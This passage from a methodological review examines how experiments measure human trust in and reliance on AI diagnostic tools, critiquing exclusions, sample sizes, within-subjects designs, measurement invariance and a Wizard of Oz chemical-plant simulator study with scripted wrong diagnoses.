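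Researchers can also cause such problems by dropping participants based on what those participants did during the experiment. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that work in two visible steps, first detecting features that people can recognise and then classifying the case from those features. In a control room, a concept bottleneck model might detect "valve commanded open" and "no flow", then classify the fault as "feed valve stuck closed".

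In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In another, 342 people sorted photographs of two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight of them. One group had no AI, another saw only the AI's answer, and a third also saw the features it had detected. The last group could switch features on or off and see whether the answer changed. All participants with AI support then rated eight statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

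About a third of the people in the interactive groups (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study) never switched a feature. Bogani and colleagues analysed trust both with and without these people. The table gives the p-values for differences between the three AI groups. The p-values for the single statement are adjusted because the researchers tested eight statements.

| | Everyone | Without people who never switched a feature |
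|---|---|---|
| *Email study* | | |
| Average of all eight statements | 0.187 | 0.133 |
| "Better than a novice human user" | 0.519 | 0.044 |
| *Bird study* | | |
| Average of all eight statements | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| "Better than a novice human user" | 0.058 | 0.048 |

Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups, before or after the exclusions. The groups differed only on the statement that the system can do the task better than a novice. People in the interactive group agreed with it less than those who saw only the AI's answer. Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the features may have partly undermined trust.

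However, they removed people only from the interactive group. Suppose all three versions of the AI produced the same level of trust. In every group, two-thirds of people like to experiment and give an average trust rating of 4.2, while the rest accept what they see and give an average of 5.1. All three groups average 4.5. Removing the accepting people from the interactive group lowers its average to 4.2. The other groups also contain accepting people, but nobody can identify them because they had no switches to ignore.

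Another reason for doubt is that the interactive group could both see and change the features, while the answer-only group could do neither. A fairer test of interaction compares the interactive group with the group that could see the features but not change them. The difference between those two groups was not significant in either the email study (p = 0.87) or the bird study (p = 0.12).

The safer analysis keeps everyone in the group the researcher assigned them to. If the complete groups differ by 0.2 points and 65 per cent of the people given the switches used them, the effect on those who used them is about 0.2 divided by 0.65, or 0.3 points. This assumes that the switches have no effect on people who don't use them, which is plausible but not certain. An operator might trust a tool more just because it can be corrected.

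The bird study also lost people unevenly through an attention check, which 196 people failed: 130 with no AI, 38 who saw only the answer, 19 who saw the features and 9 in the interactive group. This removed roughly three in ten people from the answer-only group but one in ten from the interactive group. Bogani and colleagues think that people who were not used to reading text on the screen may have overlooked the instructions for the check.

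The researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to the depleted groups instead of at random. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned randomly. That analysis addresses the non-random assignment but not the attention checks, which also removed people from the first 400. Checking attention before assigning people to groups would avoid this problem.

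### When trust scores do not differ

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports that trust stayed about the same while behaviour changed. Online participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 points for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other.

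Participants rated the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" on a slider 31 times, once before using the aid and then after every ten images. Holland and colleagues also recorded the switch rate, which they call dependence.

The two groups' average trust was almost the same (p = 0.82). This comparison is not very informative, because both groups went through the same six levels of reliability, with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time overall. Comparing how trust changed across the blocks is more informative, but there was no sign that it rose in one group and fell in the other (p = 0.74). Dependence did follow reliability, rising by about 2 percentage points per block in one group and falling by about 3 in the other. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001).

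Failing to find a difference in trust does not show that reliability affects only behaviour. For overall trust, the published result is compatible with a difference of up to about half a standard deviation. Holland and colleagues do not give a confidence interval for the difference in trends, which is the one that matters. To show that trust hardly moved, a researcher would need an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance what change is too small to matter, say 5 points on a 100-point slider, and then showing that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

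Participants may also have struggled to tell that the aid was changing. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance. Without feedback, their main clue would have been how often the aid agreed with them. Someone who is right on 70 per cent of the images would agree with a useless aid half the time and with a perfect one 70 per cent of the time, a small change to notice over 300 images. An operator who hears from maintenance that a diagnosis was wrong has a much better clue.

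The change in dependence could even have happened without any change in how willing people were to follow the aid. When a perfect aid disagrees with someone, that person's first answer is always wrong. When an aid is right only half the time, many disagreements involve right first answers. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and so give them up more easily. Suppose someone who is right 70 per cent of the time switches in 50 per cent of disagreements when wrong and 30 per cent when right:

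$$\text{switch rate at 50\% reliability}=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.3=0.36$$

At 100 per cent reliability, the switch rate rises by 14 percentage points to 0.50, although the person behaves in exactly the same way. This increase is comparable in size to the changes in the experiment. Researchers could test whether people had become more willing to follow the aid by comparing switch rates on images where people were equally confident in their first answers.

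Exclusions also add to the uncertainty. Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people but analysed only 80 (40 in each group), because they dropped everyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7 per cent of the time. They thought these people were unlikely to have been paying attention. But someone who trusts the aid completely has little reason to work hard on a first answer, so the rule may have removed some of the most trusting participants. The paper does not report how many people were excluded from each group.

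In an earlier experiment with a similar design, Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell in both groups, even where the aid was improving. Their participants did not have to answer before seeing the aid's advice. Holland and colleagues think this may explain the different results, since a first answer gives people something to compare the advice with.

### How many people a comparison needs

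The number of people needed in each group depends mostly on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. For a comparison of two averages, it is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, known as 80 per cent power. An exact calculation gives slightly higher numbers, about 64 people per group for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and 45 for 0.6. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

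Few plants can spare 90 operators for an experiment. With ten per group, a study has 80 per cent power only if the true difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, more than twice the difference between the moderate and baseline weather tools. If the true difference were 0.6 standard deviations, the study would have about a one in four chance of detecting it. A study that did detect it would also overestimate it, because the observed difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. Small studies with significant results therefore tend to overestimate how much a tool affects trust.

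One way to need fewer people is to measure their propensity to trust machines beforehand. If the researcher takes these differences between people into account, the remaining variation in trust scores is smaller and the effect of the tool is easier to see. With a correlation of $r$ between propensity and later trust, the number needed falls to

$$n_{\text{adjusted}}\approx n\,(1-r^2)$$

If propensity to trust correlates at 0.5 with trust in the tool, adjusting for it reduces the number of people needed per group from 64 to 48. The correlations that McGrath and colleagues found for good AI systems would reduce the number to between 54 and 35, but they found no clear correlation for bad ones. The usual adjustment assumes the same relationship in both groups. If propensity correlates at 0.5 with trust in the good version of a tool and not at all with trust in the bad version, this adjustment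 reduces the number needed by only about 6 per cent, or four people per group.

The adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the groups. If the group with the better tool happens to score 0.3 points higher on propensity to trust, and each point of propensity goes with 0.4 points of trust, then 0.12 points of the difference in trust come from the people rather than the tool, and the researcher subtracts them.

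Researchers should take the baseline measure before people use the tool, because a bad experience with it could make someone say they distrust machines in general. Adjusting for that answer would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Holland and colleagues had a suitable trust rating from before the first block, but their published analysis compared only the blocks. Bogani and colleagues asked at the end about experience with AI.

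### Giving both versions to the same people

A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own baseline. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives this efficiency as the general argument for the design. If people's ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.5, about 34 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 128 split between two separate groups.

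When the same people use both tools, trust carries over from one to the next. The equation for gradual changes in trust from the pasteuriser research can show how much this matters. Suppose trust settles at 7 out of 10 with a good tool and at 4 with a bad one, and that each fault closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap. After five faults with the second tool, someone who had settled at 4 with the bad tool reaches only 6.0 with the good one, and someone who switched the other way is still at 5.0.

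| | First session | Second session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Bad tool | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Here half the participants start with one tool and half with the other (counterbalancing), but the difference in trust still shrinks from 3 points to 2. Ten faults in the second session would raise the difference to about 2.7. Counterbalancing also works less well if trust falls faster than it recovers, because carry-over then differs between the two orders.

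To avoid carry-over, a researcher can compare ratings from the first session only. With 34 participants, this leaves 17 per group, enough to detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation.

Greenwald also mentions practice and sensitisation. Operators have more experience when they diagnose the second set of faults. They may notice that the two tools differ only in, say, a confidence figure, guess that the study is about confidence figures, and rate the tools accordingly.

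A study of AI diagnostics can have the same operators use every tool or assign a separate group to each. The choice depends largely on whether operators can forget one tool when they judge the next. They can judge two screen layouts one after the other fairly well. But if a tool confidently gives them a wrong diagnosis, they will probably remember it when they use the next tool, especially if the two look alike. In that case, separate groups are better, even though they need more people.

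### What people compare the tool with

Using separate groups avoids carry-over, but the groups may rate by different standards. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people how large the number 9 was, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and another group how large 221 was. The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum proposed that people compared 9 with small numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

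*Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) showed that this explanation was wrong for 9 and 221. The original scale gave the same result as before, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But when people used a slider with no numbers on it, the averages were 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221. The rating for 221 was also higher on a scale from 1 to 1,000. More than half of the people who rated 9 on the original scale gave it a 9, as if the question had been where 9 lies between 1 and 10.

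Birnbaum's warning still holds, however. With the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009, which is the same number, and −2 as larger than 2. The extra zeros probably made people think of numbers up to 999, and the minus sign probably made them think of negative numbers. Random assignment does not prevent this, because even groups of similar people can give different ratings when the question brings different things to mind.

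Similarly, the question "To what extent do you trust this tool?" does not specify a standard of comparison. An operator may compare the tool with her own judgement, an experienced colleague, last year's software or a tool that never makes mistakes. A very good tool may also raise expectations. If operators whose tool is right 95 per cent of the time start to expect near-perfection, they may rate it the same as other operators rate one that is right 85 per cent of the time. This could explain why people trusted the moderately accurate and most accurate weather tools almost equally, though the data cannot confirm it.

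Using a separate group for each condition may also make differences between conditions look smaller. According to *Assessing Information Integration Processes Using Between- or Within-Subjects Designs*, ratings from people who saw only one condition seemed to cover a narrower range than ratings from people who saw every condition.

Researchers can give participants a common standard. They could let every participant diagnose the same few faults with the same reference tool before assigning them to different versions, then ask whether they trust their version more or less than the reference tool. Or they could replace "extremely" and "not at all" with answers that have a fixed meaning, such as "I would check fewer than one in ten of its diagnoses", though this shifts the question from trust towards reliance intention. Bogani and colleagues found a difference on only one of eight statements,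 which was also the only one to name a standard, a novice human user. Naming a standard may have helped reveal the difference, but a single statement, after uneven exclusions, is weak evidence for this.

### Whether two groups read the questions alike

Groups can also differ in what they take the words to mean, and the questionnaire then lacks measurement invariance. To test for invariance, researchers use a model in which each answer depends partly on the person's trust:

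$$x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j T_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to item $j$, and $T_i$ is the person's trust. The loading, $\lambda_j$, is how much the answer changes when trust rises by one unit. The intercept, $\tau_j$, is the expected answer at a fixed level of trust, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the answer. The levels of invariance each add a requirement:

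- *Configural invariance* means that the same items belong together in both groups. It fails if novices treat "I am wary of the system" as a statement of distrust, while experts treat it as a statement about their own professionalism.
- *Metric invariance* means that the loadings are also equal. Novices may take "The system is reliable" to mean that its diagnoses are usually right, and experts may take it to mean that the software seldom crashes. The experts' answers would then hardly change with their trust in the diagnoses. Researchers need this level to compare how strongly trust relates to something else in each group.
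- *Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts are equal too, so that people with equal trust give the same answers on average. Researchers need it to compare average scores.
- *Strict invariance* adds equal amounts of unexplained variation. Comparing the groups' average trust does not require it.

Scalar invariance is the level that matters most for determining which group trusts a tool more. Suppose a novice and an expert trust a tool equally, but the expert's training has taught her to be wary of every instrument. She therefore scores 2 points higher on each of the three TPA items about wariness, suspicion and harmful outcomes. After reverse scoring, her average across the 12 items is 0.5 points lower (6 divided by 12). That is nearly as large as the difference between the baseline and moderate weather tools, even though she trusts the tool as much as the novice does.

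To test invariance, researchers fit the model to both groups together. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then require the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If the model fits clearly worse after either requirement is added, that level of invariance does not hold. When only one or two items cause the worse fit, researchers can let those items differ between groups and base the comparison on the others.

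Checking statistically that a questionnaire measures trust the same way in each group usually takes at least about 100 people per group, which rules it out for most studies of operators. A smaller study can still compare the groups item by item. If experts' trust scores are lower than novices' only on the items about wariness and suspicion, the experts' training is a better explanation than a lack of trust in the tool. Before the study starts, researchers can also ask a few people from each group what each statement means to them.

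Random assignment makes it likely that both groups interpret the items the same way at the start, but using different tools can still change how they interpret them. In the weather experiment, for example, "The system" meant a radar display to one group and a radar display that also showed a probability to the others.

### Groups that already existed

Experts and novices, or operators at different plants, may also differ in several ways that could explain a difference in trust, and no questionnaire can solve this problem. Suppose operators at a plant with an AI diagnostic tool trust AI more than operators at a plant without one. The tool may have increased their trust, or managers may have bought it because these operators were already enthusiastic. The plants may also differ in the age of their equipment, their training and how recently they had an accident. Groups that researchers form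 from what they observe, such as operators who check diagnoses and those who do not, have the same problem.

Adjusting for propensity to trust helps only partly when comparing groups. In a randomised study, the adjustment removes chance differences and makes the result more precise. With existing groups, it removes only the differences that the researcher measured, and it removes them incompletely if the measurements were imprecise.

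*Experimental Design*, an online textbook chapter, distinguishes random assignment from random sampling. Randomly assigning participants to versions supports the conclusion that the version caused the difference, while randomly sampling who takes part supports applying the result to a wider population. Parmar and Thomas used random assignment, but their students were not a random sample of pilots, let alone of control-room operators. They list the use of students as an important limitation.

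In a plant, researchers often have to assign whole crews, because operators who share a console see the same screen. Members of a crew also influence each other's opinions, so ten operators in two crews provide less information than ten who work separately. The number of people needed rises by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the size of the crew and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in trust that lies between crews. With crews of five and a share of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the 64 people per group become about 115, or 23 crews. If a company installs the tool in one control room and compares it with another, there is only one control room in each group, and no number of operators can separate the effect of the tool from other differences between the rooms.

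### Whether trust caused the reliance

If a randomised experiment finds that a better tool increases both trust and reliance, the tool caused both increases, but operators did not necessarily rely on it more because they trusted it more. They might have relied on it more because its diagnoses more often matched what they saw on their screens, and the trust might have come later.

Researchers often use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a tool's effect on reliance passes through trust. Suppose the better tool raises trust by 0.5 points and the share of diagnoses that operators follow by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that, among operators with the same tool, each extra point of trust is associated with a share 8 percentage points higher. The analysis would then attribute 0.5 × 8 = 4 of the 10 percentage points to trust.

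The figure of 8 is the weakest part of this calculation because the researcher randomly assigned the tools but not the operators' trust. Operators who trust the tool more than their colleagues do may also be less confident in their own diagnoses, and might follow more advice for that reason alone. If an extra point of trust adds only 2 percentage points, then trust accounts for 1 of the 10, not 4. A larger sample would make the estimate of 8 more precise but would not remove any bias caused by differences in confidence.

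Performance can also affect trust. Among students using the most accurate weather tool, those with higher trust scores tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.53. With the baseline tool, the correlation was only −0.16. The students filled in the trust scale after making all their decisions, so their answers cannot have caused those decisions. Parmar and Thomas suggest that people may need to perform reasonably well with a system before they trust it.

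Researchers sometimes infer trust from reliance alone. Bogani and colleagues explored whether people rejected the AI's correct answers more often after seeing it detect a feature wrongly, and called this a behavioural measure of trust. For people who could not change the features, each wrong feature reduced the odds of a correct classification by an estimated 28 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a large reduction to an increase. Even a clear result would not have shown that trust had changed, because someone who sees "striped chest" listed for a bird with a plain chest has good reason to doubt that particular answer, whatever they think of the system in general.

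A stronger test would change trust while keeping the diagnoses the same. The researcher could randomly assign operators to read either a favourable or a neutral account of the tool's record at other plants, then have them all use the tool on the same faults. Parmar and Thomas withheld information about accuracy because it can distort how people use a tool, but this experiment would depend on that influence. If the favourable account increased both trust and reliance, trust would be a plausible cause of the increased reliance, but not the only one. Operators might also follow the tool more often if they took the account as a hint that their managers expected them to.

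## A chemical plant simulator with wrong AI diagnoses

In *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, Ung (2025) gave 20 chemical engineering students in Montreal an AI diagnosis for each of two simulated plant faults. One diagnosis was deliberately wrong. After it, the students reported less trust in the tool, but 85 per cent of them took the wrong corrective action. Ung counts these students as having followed the diagnosis, which would mean a wide gap between trust and reliance, but they could have taken the wrong action without believing the tool.

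### Two faults and a scripted tool

The simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard test case in process control. It has five main units and makes two liquid products, mostly from gases. Operators can adjust 12 inputs and watch 41 measurements. The students worked with an open-source interface from *PER4Mance* (2022), which uses alarm data and thresholds from a real chemical plant. One screen showed the main performance figures, a plant diagram, the list of alarms and the diagnostic tool. The other showed trends for each unit and the valve controls.

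Ung used Faults 1 and 6 because they are the only two of the simulator's 20 built-in faults that cause an alarm flood. In Fault 6, the plant loses its supply of reactant A. The first alarm is for low flow in feed A, which points straight to the source, and Ung had classed this fault as easy in an earlier experiment. Students had to either say that feed A was lost or pause the plant. In Fault 1, the ratio of A to C in the feed changes. This fault is harder because most of its alarms are for knock-on effects elsewhere in the plant. Students could solve it by opening the valve for A by hand.

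Ung used the Wizard of Oz method, in which researchers produce the output that participants believe comes from an AI. The researchers wrote the tool's messages in advance. The first appeared after three alarms, and updates followed after six, nine and twelve. Fault 1 set off 15 alarms in all, and Fault 6 set off 27. The confidence figures added up to 100 per cent when a message listed two or three possible causes, but a cause listed alone had a figure of 90 per cent. Students could press a button to highlight the alarms behind a diagnosis.

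The correct and wrong versions differed only in the diagnosis. The alarms, readings and highlighting were the same, so a student who studied them could still find the real cause. Neither version recommended an action, because Ung wanted students to work out a response instead of carrying out an instruction.

Two days beforehand, the students watched a training video with four example faults. At the start of the session, the researchers warned them that the AI could make mistakes and give a wrong diagnosis. Each student then handled both faults, in one of four orders:

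| Students | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fault 1, correct diagnosis | Fault 6, wrong diagnosis |
| 5 | Fault 1, wrong diagnosis | Fault 6, correct diagnosis |
| 5 | Fault 6, correct diagnosis | Fault 1, wrong diagnosis |
| 5 | Fault 6, wrong diagnosis | Fault 1, correct diagnosis |

The researchers timed each student from the first alarm to the corrective action and marked the action as a pass or a fail. They also measured situational awareness, which is how well people notice what is going on, understand it and anticipate what comes next. To do this, they paused the simulator three times, blanked the screens and asked six questions about the plant. The pauses came before the fault, after ten alarms and after the corrective action.

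After each scenario, the students answered ten questions on a five-point scale, which Ung had adapted from a questionnaire by Lyons and Guznov. Four questions covered trust in the AI versus trust in people, and six covered reliance intention. Ung averaged all ten into a "global trust" score. Because six of the ten questions are about what people would do, this score mostly measures reliance intention, and a fall in both the global trust and reliance intention scores is little more than one finding.

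### Slower responses and lower trust

The students took more than twice as long to act when the diagnosis was wrong:

| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, Fault 1 | 64.3 s | 141.4 s | t(19) = −4.88 |
| Response time, Fault 6 | 67.9 s | 173.8 s | t(19) = −9.02 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 63.78 | 68.20 | Not significant |
| Global trust | Higher | Lower | F(1,19) = 5.52 |
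| Trust in the AI versus people | Higher | Lower | F(1,19) = 4.47 |
| Reliance intention | Higher | Lower | F(1,19) = 4.28 |
| Situational awareness | Higher | Lower | F(1,19) = 28.44 |

Ung reports all three trust results as significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires an F of at least 4.38 with these degrees of freedom. Global trust is significant (p = 0.03), trust in the AI versus people is only just significant (p = 0.048), and reliance intention falls just short (p = 0.052). The difference between 0.048 and 0.052 is trivial, and the scores all moved in the same direction, but the evidence that reliance intention fell is weaker than the thesis suggests.

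The effect on situational awareness was much clearer. Before the fault, when the tool had not displayed anything, the students' scores were about the same in both conditions. After ten alarms, those with a wrong diagnosis knew less about the state of the plant, and the difference was greater after the corrective action. Even their scores for noticing what was happening were lower, although both versions displayed the same alarms and readings. Perhaps they looked less at the readings that did not fit the diagnosis. The difference after the corrective action may also have arisen because a wrong action leaves the plant in a different and probably more confusing state.

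Ung interprets the slow responses as hesitation to rely on the tool. That is likely for some students, but a student who fully believes a wrong diagnosis may also be slow, because they are looking for a fix to a problem that does not exist. In Fault 6, students who had the correct diagnosis could also pass by saying that feed A was lost, which takes less time than finding and adjusting a valve.

Measuring response times from the first alarm also makes them harder to interpret, because the tool displayed its first message only at the third. Evenly spaced alarms would have been about 35 seconds apart in both faults, so the first message would have appeared after about 70 seconds, later than the average response with a correct diagnosis. The alarms probably came closer together at the start, because the tool could not have affected response times so strongly if most students had acted before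 it displayed anything. Still, some students may have acted before the first message, and others while the tool was listing several possible causes. A record of which message was on the screen when each student acted would show who had a definite diagnosis to follow.

### How many students followed the wrong diagnosis

Ung reports that students were more likely to take the right action when the diagnosis was correct, with an odds ratio of 6.93. The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of fails, and the odds ratio compares these odds between the two conditions. If 85 per cent of the 20 students failed with a wrong diagnosis, then 17 failed and 3 passed. Only one result for the correct diagnosis then gives the reported ratio:

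$$\frac{11/9}{3/17}=\frac{11\times17}{9\times3}\approx 6.93$$

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 9 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 3 | 17 |

So nine of the 20 students failed even though the tool had given them the right cause. Some may have rejected the tool's answer, and others may have accepted it but chosen the wrong remedy. For example, a student who reads that feed A is low might reasonably open its valve. That is the right response to Fault 1, but it is useless in Fault 6 because there is no feed left.

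Students could fail for the same reasons when the diagnosis was wrong. A student might have rejected the diagnosis but failed to find the real cause, or found the cause but not the remedy. In either case, Ung counts the student as having followed the tool. The opposite error is also possible, because pausing the plant counted as a pass in Fault 6 and a student might have paused it in confusion.

How many really followed the wrong diagnosis depends on how well students would have done alone. Suppose everyone who followed it failed, and a share $b$ of those who rejected it failed as well. If $f$ is the share who followed it, then

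$$0.85=f+(1-f)\,b,\qquad f=\frac{0.85-b}{1-b}$$

| Failure rate among students who rejected the diagnosis | Implied share who followed it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 45% | 73% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 85% | 0% |

Ung's figure is right only if every student who rejected the diagnosis solved the fault. That is unlikely, because 45 per cent of students failed even when shown the correct cause. Students working alone would probably have failed at least that often, which would mean that 73 per cent or less followed the wrong diagnosis. However, the students who rejected it may have been better than average, which would make the true share higher. With only 20 students, the failure rate with the wrong diagnosis is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 62 to 97 per cent.

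The results for Fault 6 are the best evidence that the tool misled people. Ten students received a wrong diagnosis for each fault. Even if all ten failed Fault 1, at least seven of the 17 failures must have been on Fault 6. That was the easier fault, since the first alarm pointed to the missing feed and students only had to say so or pause the plant. The wrong diagnosis probably contributed to these failures, unless Fault 6 was much harder for these students than Ung thought.

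A third condition without the tool would have supplied the missing failure rate. Ung's earlier experiment had such a condition, with the same two faults and students from the same university, but it did not measure whether the students took the right action.

Recording which diagnosis each student accepted would be better still. The researchers could have asked students for the most likely cause just before the corrective action, or had them select it on the screen. This would separate students who followed the tool's wrong diagnosis from those who chose the right cause but turned the wrong valve. However, the question might make some students reconsider the diagnosis.

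### Different people on the same fault

Each student faced each fault only once. Students who received the correct AI diagnosis for Fault 1 received the wrong one for Fault 6, and vice versa. The response times of 64.3 and 141.4 seconds for Fault 1 therefore come from two different groups of ten students.

Ung nevertheless reports paired t-tests, which compare each person with themselves, although there were no pairs for a single fault. The 19 degrees of freedom would fit 20 pairs, whereas two separate groups of ten have 18. If the calculation treated the data as 20 pairs, the test statistics may be about 1.4 times too large. Dividing by 1.4 leaves about 3.5 for Fault 1 and 6.4 for Fault 6, both still significant.

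A better reason to believe the result is that the group that was slower on Fault 1, with a wrong diagnosis, was faster on Fault 6, with a correct one. If its members had simply been less able, they should have been slower on both faults.

The trust results are less affected by differences between people, because Ung analysed both faults together. Every student gave one trust rating after a correct diagnosis and one after a wrong diagnosis, and each fault appeared equally often in both conditions. Trust could still carry over from the first scenario to the second. This design cannot show whether a wrong diagnosis reduces trust more for an easy fault than for a difficult one, because that comparison is again between different people. Ung found no such difference, but with ten students per group the experiment could easily have missed one.

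For the passes and fails, Ung used Fisher's exact test, which treats the 40 results as if they came from 40 people. McNemar's test would suit the data better because it is based on the students who passed in one condition and failed in the other. The published figures do not show how many students did so, but they put p between 0.008 (if all three students who passed with a wrong diagnosis also passed with a correct one) and 0.057 (if all three failed with a correct one). The correct diagnosis probably helped, although the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

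### Less trust after the mistake

Ung concludes that there was a "disconnect" between students' reported trust and their reliance on the tool. A simpler explanation is the timing of the questionnaire, which students filled in at the end of each scenario, after they had acted. A student could have believed the wrong diagnosis, acted on it, and lost trust only when the plant failed to recover. Her reliance would then have matched her trust when she acted, and her lower reliance intention would have described what she planned to do next time.

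To show that students relied on a tool they already distrusted, a researcher would need to either measure trust while the diagnosis is on the screen and before the student acts, or give students a second wrong diagnosis. If students whose trust fell after the first diagnosis followed the second just as readily, that would show a gap between their trust and their reliance.

The fall in trust was also moderate, since an F of 5.52 corresponds to an average fall of about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal distribution, about three in ten students trusted the tool at least as much after the wrong diagnosis as after the correct one. Ung analysed trust and corrective actions separately, so it is unclear whether these were the students who failed. Ung also describes reliance intentions as low, but the test shows only that they were lower than after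 a correct diagnosis. If they had fallen from 4.2 to 3.8 on the five-point scale, for example, students would still mostly have intended to rely on the tool.

Trust may influence behaviour less than the idea of a disconnect assumes. Most theories of alarm systems hold that reliability affects trust, which then guides what operators do. Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that recent research had failed to confirm this role for trust.

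Ung offers several reasons why students would follow a tool they did not trust. One is that their workload may have left them too little capacity to check the diagnosis. This is plausible because workload ratings were high in both conditions, but testing it would require varying the alarm rate, and the study had no quieter condition. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation, since students with a wrong diagnosis spent more than twice as long on the problem before acting.

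Inexperience is a stronger explanation. The students were using the simulator for the first time, and nearly half failed even with correct advice. People who can't diagnose a fault themselves have little basis for doubting the tool's answer. But inexperience could equally explain why students rejected the tool's advice and still failed, so it doesn't help establish how many followed that advice.

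Ung also suggests that students trusted the tool more than its capabilities deserved. This is hard to reconcile with Ung's explanation elsewhere in the discussion that trust was low because students had not had any successful experience with the tool. Half of them had, because they received the correct diagnosis first. Students did not rate their trust before the first fault, so the experiment cannot show whether they began with too much.

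Lee and Moray found that people compare their trust in automation with their confidence in themselves, which may fit the results better. A student could trust the tool less than she did ten minutes ago and still trust it more than her own diagnosis. If she can find the cause of two faults in ten alone and thinks the tool is right about five, it is sensible to follow it. The displayed confidence of 90 per cent for a single cause would have given her another reason to do so. Ung did not measure self-confidence, so this explanation remains untested.

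### Gaze as a sign of checking

Following a wrong diagnosis after studying the alarms is a different mistake from following it without looking at them, and eye tracking can help to distinguish the two. Ung used it in the earlier experiment, in which 20 students handled two faults, one with a correct diagnostic tool and one with the tool switched off. The students wore glasses with an outward-facing camera and a sensor that followed their eyes.

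With the tool on, the students spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the alarm list and a larger share on the plant's main performance figures. They also looked at the tool's part of the screen more often, which is unsurprising because it displayed only "Fault found: Unknown" when the tool was off. Ung found no significant differences for the screen with the detailed trends and valve controls.

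The researchers lost 15 of the 40 recordings to technical problems. The remaining 25 came from 16 students, so nine students had both recordings and seven had only one. Only those nine could be compared with themselves, but the published tests use the degrees of freedom for 16 complete pairs. The result for the alarm list was F(1,15) = 4.59, barely above the significance threshold of 4.54, so a few more recordings could easily have changed the conclusion.

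Ung considers it an advantage that students looked less at the alarm list, because a flood of alarms can overwhelm people. The students' overall situational awareness was higher with the tool. For the period after Fault 1, however, the results section gives awareness scores of 73 per cent with the tool and 88 per cent without it, which the discussion describes as an improvement. The tool had no significant effect on workload, although the thesis summary lists reduced workload as a benefit.

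Students could also have used the alarm list to discover that a diagnosis was wrong. Looking away from it saves time when the tool is right, but a student who does so can miss evidence of a wrong diagnosis, such as the first alarm in Fault 6. The earlier experiment had no wrong diagnoses, and Ung did not measure gaze in the later one.

An experiment combining the two could record where people look between the first diagnosis and the corrective action. For a wrong diagnosis in Fault 6, the researcher would look for glances at the first alarm and at the flow of feed A. If students who look at these are more likely to reject the diagnosis, gaze is a useful sign of checking. If students who accept the diagnosis look just as often as those who reject it, they probably need help interpreting the readings rather than a reminder to check them.

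The total time on each part of the screen would be a poor substitute. Ung measured shares of viewing time, so more time spent reading the tool's messages leaves a smaller share for everything else, even if students study the alarms for as many seconds as before. Looking at a reading also doesn't prove that someone has understood it. Presses of the button that highlighted the alarms behind each diagnosis could be a second sign of checking. A simulator can log every press without special equipment or lost recordings, but a press shows only that a person wanted to see the tool's evidence.

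### The limits of a Wizard of Oz tool

Ung chose the Wizard of Oz method because training a real diagnostic algorithm would have taken too much time and money. The method also gave the researchers full control over the errors, since they could use a script to give ten people the same wrong answer to the same fault. With a real AI, they might have had to wait through many faults for a wrong diagnosis, and different students might have seen different mistakes.

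The script could not respond to anything the students did, as Ung acknowledges. It also could not learn from new data. If a student opened a valve and the readings changed, a real tool might have revised its diagnosis, but the script would have continued with the next message. Students who noticed this might have trusted the tool less or suspected that there was no AI. Researchers can ask about such suspicions at the end of a session and report how many participants had them.

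A bigger difference is how often the tools are wrong. The scripted tool got half of its diagnoses wrong. Ung describes an alarm flood classifier by Lucke and colleagues that was right in an average of 92.2 per cent of cases from an offshore oil and gas plant. An operator using that classifier would typically see about a dozen correct answers for every wrong one, and might have stopped checking by the time a wrong one appeared. The experiment may therefore underestimate how readily people follow a wrong diagnosis from a tool that has usually been right.

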